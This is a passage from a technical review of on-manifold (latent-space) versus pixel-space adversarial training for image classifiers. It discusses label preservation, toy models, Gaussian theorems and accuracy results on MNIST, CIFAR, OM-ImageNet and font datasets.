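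Gowal and colleagues conceded that such a split is rarely available, because people don't always know which variations should affect the label. The right split also depends on the task, not the generator. Skin tone, make-up and lighting don't affect whether a person is smiling, but for a hair-colour classifier the fine levels would determine the label. The attack never changes the coarse levels, so it can't find errors that involve shape or pose, which include many of the confusions between digits or animals.

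They also tested the method on digits they had coloured themselves, where the assumption was certain to hold. Colour was linked to the digit in the training set and random in the test set. One version used only red, green and blue, with a linear classifier and a StyleGAN trained on digits of which 99.9% were red. Random mixing reached 53.56% accuracy on the test set and AdvMix reached 85.00%, because AdvMix searched for the rare colours that random sampling mostly missed. With balanced colours, random mixing was slightly better, at 88.55% against 85.07% for AdvMix.

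### How dual training secures its labels

Dual Manifold Adversarial Training (DMAT), Lin and colleagues' combination of pixel and latent attacks, uses only one of these safeguards, a small radius. They trained one StyleGAN on all ten of their ImageNet classes and describe no label input to it. The attack can change every level of the code, including the coarse levels that Gowal and colleagues left alone. The original label is protected by the small radius, η = 0.02, and by the choice of classes, which are broad groups of ImageNet categories whose codes may lie further apart than those of the digits 5 and 6.

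The best evidence that this works is that latent training on these images raised clean accuracy, whereas training with the class-agnostic VAE-GANs of Stutz and colleagues had lowered it. Accuracy would probably not have risen if many labels had changed, but it could have if only a modest share had. There is still some reason for caution, because Lin and colleagues observed that after a classifier was trained against latent attacks, those attacks had to change the meaningful regions of an image more strongly to succeed, and those regions determine its class.

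Xiao and colleagues' work with conditional generators leaves open whether a perturbed code keeps its label when the images are photographs. Xiao and colleagues adopted Lin and colleagues' ImageNet settings, and all but one of their ImageNet accuracy figures are identical to those Lin and colleagues had published.

### What people see in the images

The direct check is to show attacked images to people and count how many keep their label, but Stutz, Lin, Gowal and their colleagues report no such count. The nearest evidence comes from software testing, where researchers use programs called test generators, some of them built on generative models, to find inputs that a classifier gets wrong. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022), two people judged whether each misclassified image still belonged to its original class.

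On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, only 38% of the valid images kept their label on average. On MNIST, methods that used a generative model kept fewer labels than those that didn't, one of which kept 99%. On ImageNet, every method kept more than 83% of the labels, and one that used a generative model kept all of them. These figures exclude images on which the two judges disagreed, and so leave out the ambiguous cases, which matter most near a class border.

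In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), GANs did well on MNIST and SVHN but worst on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Diffusion models, a newer type of generator that makes an image by removing noise step by step, preserved up to 32 times more labels than GANs on CIFAR-10 under strong perturbations. On ImageNet, diffusion models kept over 86% of the labels for pizza but only slightly more than half for teddy bears, so an average over classes can hide a class whose labels often change.

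Test generators differ from the attacks used in latent training, and a radius as small as 0.02 may well preserve more labels than these figures suggest. But both kinds of search select images that the classifier gets wrong, and this selection favours label changes. A stricter check would use the measures in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), where human evaluators can answer "unsure" and rate each image's realism from 0 to 1. These measures would separate images whose class has changed from images that show nothing recognisable.

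### When the generator is poor

The other way a perturbed code can yield a bad training example is by decoding to an unrecognisable image. Stutz and colleagues had this problem on CelebA, where their VAE-GANs encoded a whole face, including hair, lighting and background, in ten numbers. Most of the attacked faces did not look very realistic. A distorted face may still be recognisable as male or female, but it trains the classifier on generator errors that do not appear in test photographs, so the benefit of latent training was smaller.

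The search makes this worse, because it can easily raise the loss by finding a picture unlike any training photograph. In *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020), latent attacks exploited parts of the latent space where the generative models had not learned to work. Codes far from the centre of the prior are rare, so the generator and the classifier are trained on few of them. Low robust accuracy under a latent attack can therefore be due as much to a weak generator as to a weak classifier.

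Researchers can keep the attack away from such codes by limiting its search, but the limits can also exclude codes that are merely unusual. Stutz and colleagues kept each code number between −2 and 2. Under a normal prior, 95% of the values of a single number fall in that range, but only about 63% of codes have all ten numbers within it, so the attacker can't reach some unusual but legitimate images. Gowal and colleagues instead started every search from a freshly sampled code and stayed close to it, which keeps the attack near codes that the generator was trained on without excluding the unusual ones. Whatever the limits, the attacker can't find kinds of image that the generator omits, such as faces in profile.

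## Why latent training and pixel training do not protect against each other's attacks

Even if every perturbed code keeps its label, latent training uses only images that the generator can make, and a pixel attack can use all the others. A toy example with two-pixel images illustrates the consequence. Class 1 has x₁ = 1, class −1 has x₁ = −1, and x₂ is 0 in both. The generator is G(z) = (z, 0), so the learned manifold is the horizontal axis. A classifier computes the score

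$$s(x) = x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

and predicts class 1 when the score is positive. A latent attack with η = 0.5 can move a class 1 image from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0), where the score is still 0.5, so the attack fails. A pixel attack with ε = 0.1 can reach (0.9, −0.1), where the score is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and the classifier is wrong.

Latent training never changes the weight of 10, because the update to that weight is proportional to x₂, which is 0 in every image the generator makes. Pixel training shrinks it, because pixel attacks produce class 1 images with x₂ = −0.1, and a smaller weight lowers the loss on these images.

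The opposite failure occurs with a classifier whose score is x₁ − 0.8. A pixel attack with ε = 0.1 lowers x₁ from 1 to 0.9 and the score to 0.1, so the classifier is still right. A latent attack with η = 0.5 lowers x₁ to 0.5 and the score to −0.3, so the classifier is wrong. Pixel training with ε = 0.1 doesn't rule out a threshold of 0.8, though it may produce a different one.

Latent training fails against pixel attacks because no value of η puts an image with x₂ ≠ 0 into the training data. Pixel training fails against latent attacks because they move images farther than ε allows, and in this example training with ε = 0.5 would prevent that. Increasing ε rarely works for real pictures. For example, thickening a pen stroke turns black pixels white, and an ℓ∞ ball large enough to allow this contains every possible image.

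### The direction of pixel attacks

Real classifiers seem to resemble the first toy classifier. Stutz and colleagues attacked the pixels of font letters and handwritten characters, and found that the attacks leave the manifold almost at right angles. They tested this by searching for the point on the manifold nearest to each attacked image, which is the original image if the attack moved it off at a right angle, but lies well away from the original if the attack moved it along the manifold. For the font letters they used the known manifold and held the font and class fixed, which made the original easier to recover. For the handwritten characters they approximated the manifold by the flat space spanned by similar training images.

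In images of handwriting, for example, the pixels near the border are black in nearly every image, so an attack that brightens them produces an image that no one would create by writing.

Stutz and colleagues also gave a reason for the right angle, based on the gradient of the loss:

1. Near an image x = G(z), the directions along the manifold are the columns of the generator's Jacobian J(z).
2. A well-trained classifier has a low loss on all images of a class. Assume that the loss is constant along the manifold near x.
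3. Then a small change to the code doesn't change the loss, so the gradient with respect to the code is zero. By the chain rule this gradient is J(z)ᵀ∇ₓL, where ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the pixels.
4. Each entry of J(z)ᵀ∇ₓL is the inner product of the pixel gradient with one direction along the manifold. All of them are zero, so the pixel gradient is perpendicular to the manifold.
5. An attack that steps along the pixel gradient therefore leaves the manifold at a right angle.

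The last step of this argument holds for ℓ2 attacks, and strictly only for their first iteration, because the image is no longer on the manifold afterwards. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the signs of the gradient's components, and the resulting vector can point in a different direction from the gradient. For example, the gradient (3, −1) is perpendicular to a manifold running along (1, 3), but its sign vector (1, −1) is at an angle of about 63 degrees to that manifold.

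The second step assumes that the loss is constant along the manifold, which cannot be exactly true. If it were, no nearby code would have a higher loss and every latent attack would fail. Stutz and colleagues fooled ordinarily trained classifiers with latent attacks, although such examples were harder to find than pixel ones. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a latent attack cut an ordinarily trained classifier's accuracy to 0.26%.

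Both observations can be explained by the weaker assumption that errors are closer in off-manifold directions, those that lead away from the manifold, than along it. In the toy example, the score x₁ + 10x₂ changes ten times as fast across the manifold as along it, so its gradient makes an angle of 84 degrees with the manifold. An ℓ2 pixel attack needs a length of about 0.1 to change the predicted class, while a latent attack needs a length of 1. Pixel attacks therefore leave the manifold almost at right angles, even though latent attacks also exist.

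### Robust accuracy on On-Manifold ImageNet

Lin and colleagues built On-Manifold ImageNet (OM-ImageNet) to test both kinds of training on images that have realistic textures and lie exactly on a learned manifold. They selected 69,480 training and 7,200 test photographs by hand from ten broad groups of ImageNet classes, with equal numbers per class, and trained a StyleGAN on the training photographs. They then inverted every photograph in both sets to get its latent code, and stored the code with the generated image, the original photograph and the label.

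According to the conference version of the paper, Lin and colleagues used codes from StyleGAN's extended latent space, W+, in which each layer of the synthesis network can receive a different code w. This makes inversion easier but also enlarges the learned manifold, since a combination of unrelated codes may not give an image that StyleGAN would produce from a random z.

They trained several classifiers with the ResNet-50 architecture, a standard 50-layer network, on OM-ImageNet images for up to 20 passes through the data. Pixel training used PGD-5 with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Latent training used η = 0.02 with either one or five attack steps. The table gives test accuracy under attack, in per cent. FGSM is the one-step fast gradient sign method. The "worst of three" column counts an image as misclassified if any of FGSM, PGD-50 or PGD with momentum fools the classifier.

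| Training | FGSM | PGD-50 | Worst of three pixel attacks | OM-PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Pixel, five steps | 48.02 | 38.88 | 38.80 | 7.23 |
| Latent, one step | 17.15 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 20.19 |
| Latent, five steps | 21.68 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 27.53 |

Latent training gave practically no protection against PGD-50, a strong pixel attack. The classifier from five-step latent training got about 18 of the 7,200 test images right, and the one-step version about 2. Latent training did raise accuracy under FGSM from 2.59% to 21.68%, but FGSM takes only one step, and an attack with more steps can cause the classifier to mislabel most of the images on which FGSM fails.

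Pixel training gave only weak protection against the latent attack, raising accuracy under that attack from 0.26% to 7.23%. Pixel training with TRADES raised it to 8.92%.

Even latent training gave only partial protection against latent attacks. Its best accuracy under OM-PGD-50 was 27.53%, compared with 78.10% on unperturbed images, although the test attack used the same generator and radius as training. Pixel training kept a larger share of its clean accuracy under the pixel attack it was trained against.

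These results don't separate the effect of an attack's direction from the effect of its size. A change of 0.02 in the latent code can change many pixels by far more than 4/255, so the pixel-trained classifier may have failed only because the latent attack was larger.

### The same pattern on MNIST and CIFAR

Xiao and colleagues ran similar experiments with a different kind of generator, a conditional VAE. On MNIST, the pixel attack had an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, and both attacks took 40 steps. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the pixel radius was 8/255, and both attacks took ten steps. All figures are test accuracies in per cent.

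| Data set and training | Pixel attack (PGD) | Latent attack (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 3.92 | 10.74 |
| MNIST, pixel | 95.51 | 15.53 |
| MNIST, latent | 2.11 | 96.78 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5.39 | 3.41 |
| CIFAR-10, pixel | 50.18 | 8.51 |
| CIFAR-10, latent | 3.21 | 26.66 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 7.31 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-100, pixel | 27.27 | 4.18 |
| CIFAR-100, latent | 1.21 | 10.75 |

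On all three data sets, each kind of training helped against its own kind of attack but did little against the other. Latent training was slightly worse than ordinary training under pixel attacks, but the accuracies were so close to zero that the differences mean little.

The MNIST results are the clearest, partly because the task is easy enough for each kind of training to work almost perfectly against its own kind of attack. The CIFAR results are harder to interpret because the generator was weak. Xiao and colleagues observed that small changes to the codes blurred the CIFAR-10 images, so they kept the radius at 0.1. Their tables give accuracy on the original images but not on unattacked reconstructions, so it isn't clear how many of the errors under the latent attack are due to blur. One step of the latent attack cut the ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy to 1.67%, so the reconstructions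 may have been difficult for it even before the attack.

Xiao and colleagues' appendix presents their ImageNet figures as the results of DMAT, so they are not an independent replication of Lin and colleagues' experiments. The two sets of figures match except for the accuracy of latent training under PGD-50, which Xiao and colleagues give as 0.03% instead of 0.25%. This is probably a copying error, because Lin and colleagues reported 0.03% for one-step latent training, while the rest of Xiao and colleagues' row comes from five-step training. The evidence on ImageNet photographs therefore comes from a single set of experiments, and the independent support comes from MNIST and CIFAR.

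### Pixel attacks restricted to some directions

Comparing attacks of equal length in pixels separates the effect of direction from that of distance. Xiao and colleagues made this comparison using the linear map that replaces the generator in their second method. The map combines the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of a class's training images, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the images along its eigenvector. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so there are 3,072 of these directions. Xiao and colleagues ran ℓ2 attacks restricted to either the directions with the highest variance (top directions) or those with the lowest (bottom directions). They treated attacks along the top directions as on-manifold and attacks along the bottom directions as off-manifold.

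An ordinarily trained Wide-ResNet-28 had 12% accuracy against attacks restricted to the top 500 directions, 22% against attacks restricted to the bottom 500, and 5.27% against attacks that could use every direction. So attacks of equal length did more damage along the top directions, which seems to conflict with the finding that pixel attacks leave the manifold.

Much of the conflict disappears if the top 500 directions are not the manifold. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10, which is the number of independent ways an image can change while staying on the data manifold. Three methods gave values of 9, 28 and 32. A curved 30-dimensional surface can extend across hundreds of directions in pixel space, but at any one image only 30 independent directions lie along it. An attack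 that freely combines 500 directions therefore moves mostly off the manifold, even if each direction has high variance across the data set.

Xiao and colleagues concluded that a classifier trained on ℓ2 pixel attacks with a radius of 0.5 is still weakest along the top directions, but their printed figures do not support this. With 1,000 directions, they report robust accuracies of 58.74% for the bottom directions and 66.43% for the top ones, which would make the bottom directions more damaging. The two labels may be swapped, since the conclusion requires the opposite order and the top directions come first in the sentence reporting the figures.

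Both numbers also conflict with the 73.22% accuracy that the same classifier had against an ℓ2 attack on all directions. An attack restricted to some directions can't do more damage than the best attack on all of them at the same radius, so both restricted accuracies should be at least about 73%. Either the radii differed or some figures are wrong. Xiao and colleagues also report a higher clean accuracy for this classifier than for the ordinary one, contrary to their CIFAR-100 results, so more labels may be swapped. Their claim that pixel training leaves the top directions exposed at equal distance needs support from another experiment.

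They also trained classifiers on attacks restricted to the top directions. These classifiers were less robust to unrestricted ℓ2 attacks than classifiers trained on unrestricted attacks, as the toy example would predict. For CIFAR-100, they report that training on attacks restricted to the bottom 3,000 directions improved robustness, with 42.89% robust accuracy against 24.60% for ordinary pixel training. However, elsewhere they give 43.92% for pixel training on CIFAR-100, which would leave no gain.

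### A Gaussian model of both failures

Xiao and colleagues also analysed a model in which both kinds of training have an exact solution. It has two equally common classes with labels 1 and −1. Images of class y come from a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ. Changing the sign of every class −1 image turns the data into a single normal distribution, and training means fitting a mean and a covariance matrix to it. The loss of an image is its negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the image is under the fitted distribution:

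$$\ell(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(u_i^\top(x-\mu))^2}{\lambda_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log \lambda_i + \text{constant}$$

Here uᵢ is the i-th eigenvector of the fitted covariance matrix and λᵢ is the variance along it. Dividing by λᵢ means a pixel attacker can raise the loss more by moving along low-variance directions. Moving an image by 0.1 from the centre raises the loss by 0.005 along a direction with variance 1, and by 0.5 along one with variance 0.01.

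The generator in this model is linear and covers only the q directions with the highest variance. If the data have no variance outside these directions, changing latent coordinate i by 0.1 moves the image by 0.1√λᵢ, where λᵢ is the variance in direction i. This raises the loss by 0.005 whatever the variance is, so a latent attacker has no reason to prefer low-variance directions. The attacker also can't move the image outside the generator's q directions.

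Theorem 5.1 gives the rise in loss under a latent attack on a distribution that the model has fitted correctly. The attack pays a penalty of L/2 for each unit of squared code change, so a high L corresponds to a small radius. If the data lie entirely within the q directions, the best attack multiplies the code by L/(L − 1), and the loss rises by

$$\frac{q}{2}\left[\left(\frac{L}{L-1}\right)^2 - 1\right]$$

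For large L, this expression is close to q/L, rather than growing in proportion to q/L² as Xiao and colleagues summarise it. With q = 10, raising L from 101 to 1,001 lowers the expression from about 0.10 to 0.01, a tenfold drop, whereas q/L² would drop almost a hundredfold. The argument still holds, because the theorem's summary understates the damage that small latent attacks do.

Theorem 5.2 covers attacks that combine the top q eigenvectors directly, with a limit on their length in pixel space. The smallest of the q variances largely determines the damage. If q covers all directions, this becomes an ordinary pixel attack. If the data also have zero variance in some direction, any step in that direction makes the image impossible under the fitted distribution, and the loss becomes infinite. In this model, pixel attacks therefore concentrate on off-manifold directions.

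The other two theorems describe the distribution that training on these attacks produces. To get an exact solution, Xiao and colleagues limited the average size of the perturbations over all images, not the size of each one. In both cases, training changes the variances but not the mean. A larger fitted variance in a direction makes the loss less sensitive to movement in that direction, so the model is more robust there. The table applies the formulas to an example with three directions, where the generator covers the first two and L = 10 in both columns.

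| Direction | True variance | Fitted after latent training (Theorem 5.3) | Fitted after pixel training (Theorem 5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, on the manifold | 1 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Second, on the manifold | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Third, off the manifold | 0.001 | 0 | 0.11 |

Latent training increases the first two variances by about the same proportion. It reduces the third to zero because the generated images don't vary in that direction, so a pixel attack that uses that direction does unlimited damage. Pixel training multiplies the third variance by 110 and the first by only 1.19. About two-thirds of the average squared length of the pixel attacker's perturbations is along the third direction and 6% is along the first, so pixel training prepares the classifier for very little movement along the first. A latent attack can move an image much further in that direction.

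In this model, the loss measures how well a distribution fits, not how many images a classifier gets wrong. The best latent attack pushes a code away from the centre of its own class, whether or not this brings the image closer to the other class. An image that moves directly away from the other class therefore has a higher loss, even though the classifier is more confident in the correct class. The theorems explain why each kind of training does not account for the other's directions, but they do not predict robust accuracy.

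Xiao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in neural networks. They generated attacked MNIST and CIFAR-10 images for each trained network and measured how much those images vary in each direction. Attacks on latent-trained networks increased the ten largest variances, while attacks on pixel-trained networks increased the smallest ones but not the largest.

### Why ordinary training leaves off-manifold weaknesses

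In the toy example, the weight of 10 on x₂ was left over from before training. Melamed and colleagues analysed a similar case in 2023, in which the data lie exactly in a flat space of low dimension, and argued that networks are vulnerable to attacks perpendicular to that space. Haldar and colleagues objected that the vulnerability disappears if training continues long enough, because the weights along the data keep growing. In the toy example, the weight on x₂ stays at 10, but a pixel attack with ε = 0.1 no longer succeeds once the weight on x₁ exceeds about 1.11. Latent training can also raise the weight on x₁. Haldar and colleagues accepted that leftover weights still matter in practice, because real networks do not train forever, but held that they are not the main cause of the vulnerability.

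Their own explanation assumes that the data form clusters, each shifted slightly off a shared flat space. The network can use these shifts to tell the clusters apart, so it learns off-manifold weights that do not disappear with longer training.

A linear example shows how harmful these weights can be. Each image has g extra pixels besides x₁, all equal to 1/√g in class 1 and −1/√g in class −1. The maximum-margin linear classifier weights every pixel by its value in class 1. It gives a class 1 image a score of 2, half from x₁ and half from the extra pixels combined. An attacker who changes every pixel by ε can lower the score by ε(1 + √g), so the attack succeeds once ε exceeds 2/(1 + √g), which is about 0.18 for 100 extra pixels and 0.02 for 10,000.

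Haldar and colleagues proved that, for ordinarily trained two-layer networks, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations needed to fool the network become smaller as the gap between the number of pixels and the intrinsic dimension grows, and the ℓ∞ size tends to zero. Accuracy on new images from the same clusters stays high. The proof assumes that training has converged and that the cluster centres are almost perpendicular to one another. The result suggests that increasing the resolution of real images without adding detail makes a classifier more vulnerable.

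Latent training may even strengthen this dependence on off-manifold pixels. Suppose that a generator reproduces the extra pixels of each class exactly, and a latent attack can change only x₁, by up to 0.5. The classifier with the widest margin under this attack halves the weight on x₁ and keeps the other weights the same. A pixel attack then succeeds at a size of about 0.14 instead of 0.18 with 100 extra pixels, and 0.015 instead of 0.02 with 10,000. In Xiao and colleagues' results, latent training also did slightly worse than ordinary training under pixel attacks, but in Lin and colleagues' results it did slightly better.

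Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, gave a second reason for off-manifold weaknesses, based on how fast a network learns. They called high-variance directions on-manifold and low-variance directions off-manifold, even when the low-variance ones help to distinguish the classes. In their example of telling birds from insects, wing length varies a lot and separates most cases, but a large insect can have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak varies little and settles the remaining cases.

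A classifier of such data has to use the low-variance feature, but gradient descent learns it slowly. The loss curves most sharply in the high-variance direction, so training needs small steps to remain stable, and these make slow progress in the low-variance direction, where the loss is much flatter. The classifier can reach 100% accuracy long before its boundary is far enough from the data to resist small perturbations. If wing length separated the classes completely, the boundary would depend only on that feature and would settle quickly. Haldar and colleagues proved these differences in speed for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks.

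They also found that training ordinary classifiers for longer, or with second-order methods, which adjust for differences in the curvature of the loss, made them much more robust without any adversarial examples. Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training, reduced this gain. The ResNets in the latent training experiments normally use batch normalization, so longer training alone may help them less.

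## What latent training does to accuracy on unperturbed images

Latent training barely helps against pixel attacks, but it can make a classifier more accurate on ordinary images, whereas pixel training usually makes it less accurate on them. Stutz and colleagues derived this gain from the general claim that "on-manifold robustness is essentially generalization". Generalization means doing well on new images from the same source as the training images. It is usually measured by test error, the share of unperturbed test images that the classifier gets wrong.

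### The argument

Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Real images lie on a manifold of few dimensions.
2. A latent attack moves an image along this manifold, so it ends at an image that the data distribution could also have produced.
3. A mistake on such an image is therefore an ordinary test error.
4. Training on these images removes such mistakes and so lowers the test error.

For the font letters, whose manifold is known, latent attacks stay on the manifold. With a learned manifold they may not, since some codes decode into images that nobody would draw or photograph. Even with a perfect generator, the attacked images may still be atypical, because the attack ignores how probable they are. For example, a code whose ten entries all equal 1 lies at a typical distance from the centre of a normal prior. An attack with η = 0.3 can move every entry to 1.3, where the probability density is about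 30 times lower. This problem doesn't arise for the font letters, because their transformation parameters are spread evenly over a fixed range.

Stutz and colleagues support the third step by pointing out that images on the manifold have non-zero probability. This is true of small regions around an image, though a single image from a continuous distribution has probability zero. A network's scores change continuously, so a clear mistake on one image implies mistakes on all images close enough to it, and together those images have non-zero probability. The argument doesn't establish how large that probability is, and the test error depends on it.

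The fourth step moves from the worst image near each original to the average over all images. Two error rates make the difference clear:

$$\text{test error} = P\big(f(x) \neq y\big)$$

$$\text{latent error} = P\big(f(G(z+\lambda)) \neq y \;\text{ for some } \|\lambda\|_\infty \le \eta\big)$$

If the generator reproduces every image exactly, the latent error can't be smaller than the test error, because the attacker can choose λ = 0, which leaves the image unchanged. A classifier with a latent error near zero must therefore be accurate. In practice the latent error stays far above zero, and lowering this upper bound on the test error doesn't necessarily lower the test error.

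### Errors that random images almost never reveal

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, studied a case where everything relevant can be measured. Their data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a point's class is the sphere it lies on. An attack that keeps a point on its sphere therefore can't change its true class.

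A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones, so its true error rate is very probably below 1 in 6 million. A PGD attack that pulled the point back onto its sphere after every step still found errors, on average only 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

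These errors are ordinary test errors in the sense of the third step, but removing all of them would lower the test error by less than 1 in 6 million. So a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still fail under an on-manifold attack.

The cause is the geometry of high dimensions. Almost all of the surface of such a sphere lies close to its equator, wherever one draws the equator. Suppose the classifier gets a round cap of the sphere wrong, and this cap holds 1% of the surface. In 500 dimensions, the edge of the cap is only about 0.10 from the equator, so a typical point is about 0.10 from an error. No other arrangement of the errors keeps them further away on average. For an error rate μ in n dimensions, the average distance d to the nearest error is therefore at most about

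$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 1 in 10 million raises this limit only from 0.10 to 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three architectures, and the distances they measured were close to the limit for each network's error rate.

Applied in the other direction, the formula supports Stutz and colleagues. If a classifier's errors are on average 0.2 away, its error rate can't be higher than about 4 in a million. On the spheres, a classifier that is robust along the manifold must therefore be accurate, though an accurate classifier may have very little robustness.

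This guarantee relies on the sphere being the same in every direction, and Gilmer and colleagues showed that MNIST is different. They constructed a set of errors that contains 1% of the digits but is on average 6.59 away from a digit in pixel space. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 0.7% of the digits, with an average distance of 1.3 to the nearest error. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified twice as many, 1.4%, with an average distance of about 5.0. These distances are for unrestricted pixel attacks, so they don't directly test the claim about latent attacks, but they show that error rate and distance to the nearest error can vary independently on real images.

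Training can also lower the average loss while raising the worst-case loss. Gilmer and colleagues built a network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients. The network makes no errors exactly when every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. They started with coefficients in that range and trained the network as usual. The average loss on test points fell, but the worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps an attack could find errors. In a related experiment with a million training points, more than half of the coefficients ended up outside the range, yet the network classified all 20 million random test points correctly because the wrong coefficients cancelled out in the sum.

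A perfect classifier existed in both experiments, so the data didn't require a trade-off between average and worst-case accuracy. Latent training doesn't require one either when every perturbed code keeps its label, because the true labelling then makes no errors on average or in the worst case. Any trade-off comes from the limits of the network, the loss or the training set.

### Why a finite training set might benefit

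Latent training certainly prevents a test error in one situation. If the code of a test image lies within η of the code of a training image from the same class, the attacker could have reached that test image during training. The test image's loss therefore can't be higher than the worst loss near the training image, so if the classifier gets that worst case right, it also gets the test image right.

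With the learned manifolds of Stutz and colleagues, a test image's code almost never lies within the attack's reach of a training image's code. Two codes of ten numbers drawn from the normal prior have about a 1 in 56 million chance of differing by at most 0.3 in every entry. Even with 4,000 training images per class, fewer than one test image in 10,000 would be that close to any of them. Any gain in accuracy must therefore come from the classifier learning something from the attacked images that also applies to other images, such as that bolder strokes don't change a digit.

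### Letters, digits, clothing and faces

Stutz and colleagues tested the claim on small convolutional networks with training sets of 250 to 40,000 images. For each size, they averaged the results of five networks trained from different random starting weights. They published the test errors only as curves, so the account below follows their descriptions of the gains.

They first looked at networks trained in the ordinary way. As the number of training images grew, both the test error and the success rate of latent attacks fell. They counted only attacks on images that the network had classified correctly, so the test errors themselves didn't raise the success rate. The success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed with the number of images. The pattern also appeared with other attacks and architectures, including versions of ResNet and VGG, two standard families of image classifiers.

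The link between latent robustness and test error is weaker evidence than it looks, because more training images could improve both without either causing the other. The link also held in cases where the argument's premises failed. It held on CelebA, even though most of the attacked faces were unrealistic, and with generators trained on all classes together, even though training on their attacked images lowered accuracy.

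Training on latent attacks is the better test. With class-specific generators or the known manifold, the results were:

| Data set | Source of the attacked images | Effect on test error |
|---|---|---|
| FONTS | Known manifold | Large improvement, above all with few training images |
| FONTS | VAE-GAN | Most of the improvement remained |
| EMNIST | VAE-GAN | Smaller but still significant improvement |
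| Fashion-MNIST | VAE-GAN | The improvement diminished |
| CelebA | VAE-GAN | The improvement diminished |

Stutz and colleagues attributed this ranking to how hard each data set is for a generator to imitate. On Fashion-MNIST they also found a weaker link between latent robustness and test error, and concluded that the attacked images were not similar enough to the real clothing images that the classifier gets wrong. The explanation is plausible, but the data sets also differ in difficulty and in how much their classes overlap, and the experiment varied all of these together.

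On the font letters, a ResNet-13 trained adversarially in pixel space needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of an ordinarily trained one. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the network having to learn the noise patterns as well as the letters.

### Attacking known transformations

If the generator is the weak point, one can do without it. In Stutz and colleagues' version without a generator, which they call adversarial transformation training, the attacker chooses the six numbers t that shift, shear, scale and rotate a training image:

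$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|t\|_\infty \le \eta} L(f_\theta(T(x_i;\, t)),\, y_i)$$

T applies the transformation to the image. On the font letters, this is the same as latent training on the known manifold, because the same transformations produced the data set. Stutz and colleagues credit Fawzi and colleagues with an earlier method of this kind, which improved accuracy on MNIST.

On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, choosing these transformations adversarially recovered the accuracy gain lost with imperfect generators, while choosing them at random helped less. The transformed images came from the original pictures, without a generator's blur, so this result supports the view that generator quality limited the gain. The comparison doesn't isolate generator quality, however, because a generator and a rotation also change different things about a picture.

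The attack probably helped more than random transformations because it finds useful examples faster. This is despite random transformations coming closer to measuring the average loss near an image, which might seem more relevant to average accuracy on test images. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of the transformed versions of an image. Over 20 passes through the data, random sampling has an 18% chance of producing at least one of these, while a successful attack produces one in every pass. The network already classifies most random versions correctly, so it learns little from them. This may also be why random perturbations of the pixels didn't help Stutz and colleagues.

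### Photographs made by a generator, and CIFAR

The later experiments report exact accuracies, but their results conflict on whether latent training raises or lowers accuracy. Lin and colleagues used OM-ImageNet, whose images are StyleGAN's copies of photographs, and Xiao and colleagues used conditional VAEs on three standard data sets. The table shows accuracy on unperturbed test images, in per cent.

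| Data set | Test images | η | Ordinary training | Pixel training | Latent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OM-ImageNet, one attack step | Generated | 0.02 | 74.72 | – | 80.77 |
| OM-ImageNet, five attack steps | Generated | 0.02 | 74.72 | 73.31 | 78.10 |
| MNIST | Original | 1 | 98.82 | 98.73 | 98.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 0.1 | 91.80 | 80.72 | 78.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 0.1 | 67.26 | 50.85 | 45.21 |

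One-step latent training reduced errors on unperturbed OM-ImageNet images by almost a quarter. But it lowered accuracy by 12.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 22 points on CIFAR-100, more than pixel training did.

One difference is that the OM-ImageNet test images were generated. They come from the same StyleGAN as the training images, so the attacked images belong to the same set as the test images, and there is no inversion error. This makes the first two steps of the argument true by construction. On CIFAR, the latent attacks gave the classifier images from a VAE, but the test used originals, so the classifier had to cope with a change in the kind of image as well as the attack. The gain on OM-ImageNet was measured on generated images and may not carry over to the original photographs.

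Training on generated images doesn't by itself explain the losses, though, because Stutz and colleagues also tested on original images and still saw gains on EMNIST. Half of each of their batches was clean images, so the classifier still trained on real ones, and their handwritten characters are much easier for a generator to copy than CIFAR photographs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the blurring of their CIFAR images to a weak generator, whose encoder gave each image very little spread in the latent space. Wong and Kolter's decoder avoided most of the blur, and training on its attacked codes lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.6 points. But their codes described corruptions like fog rather than image content.

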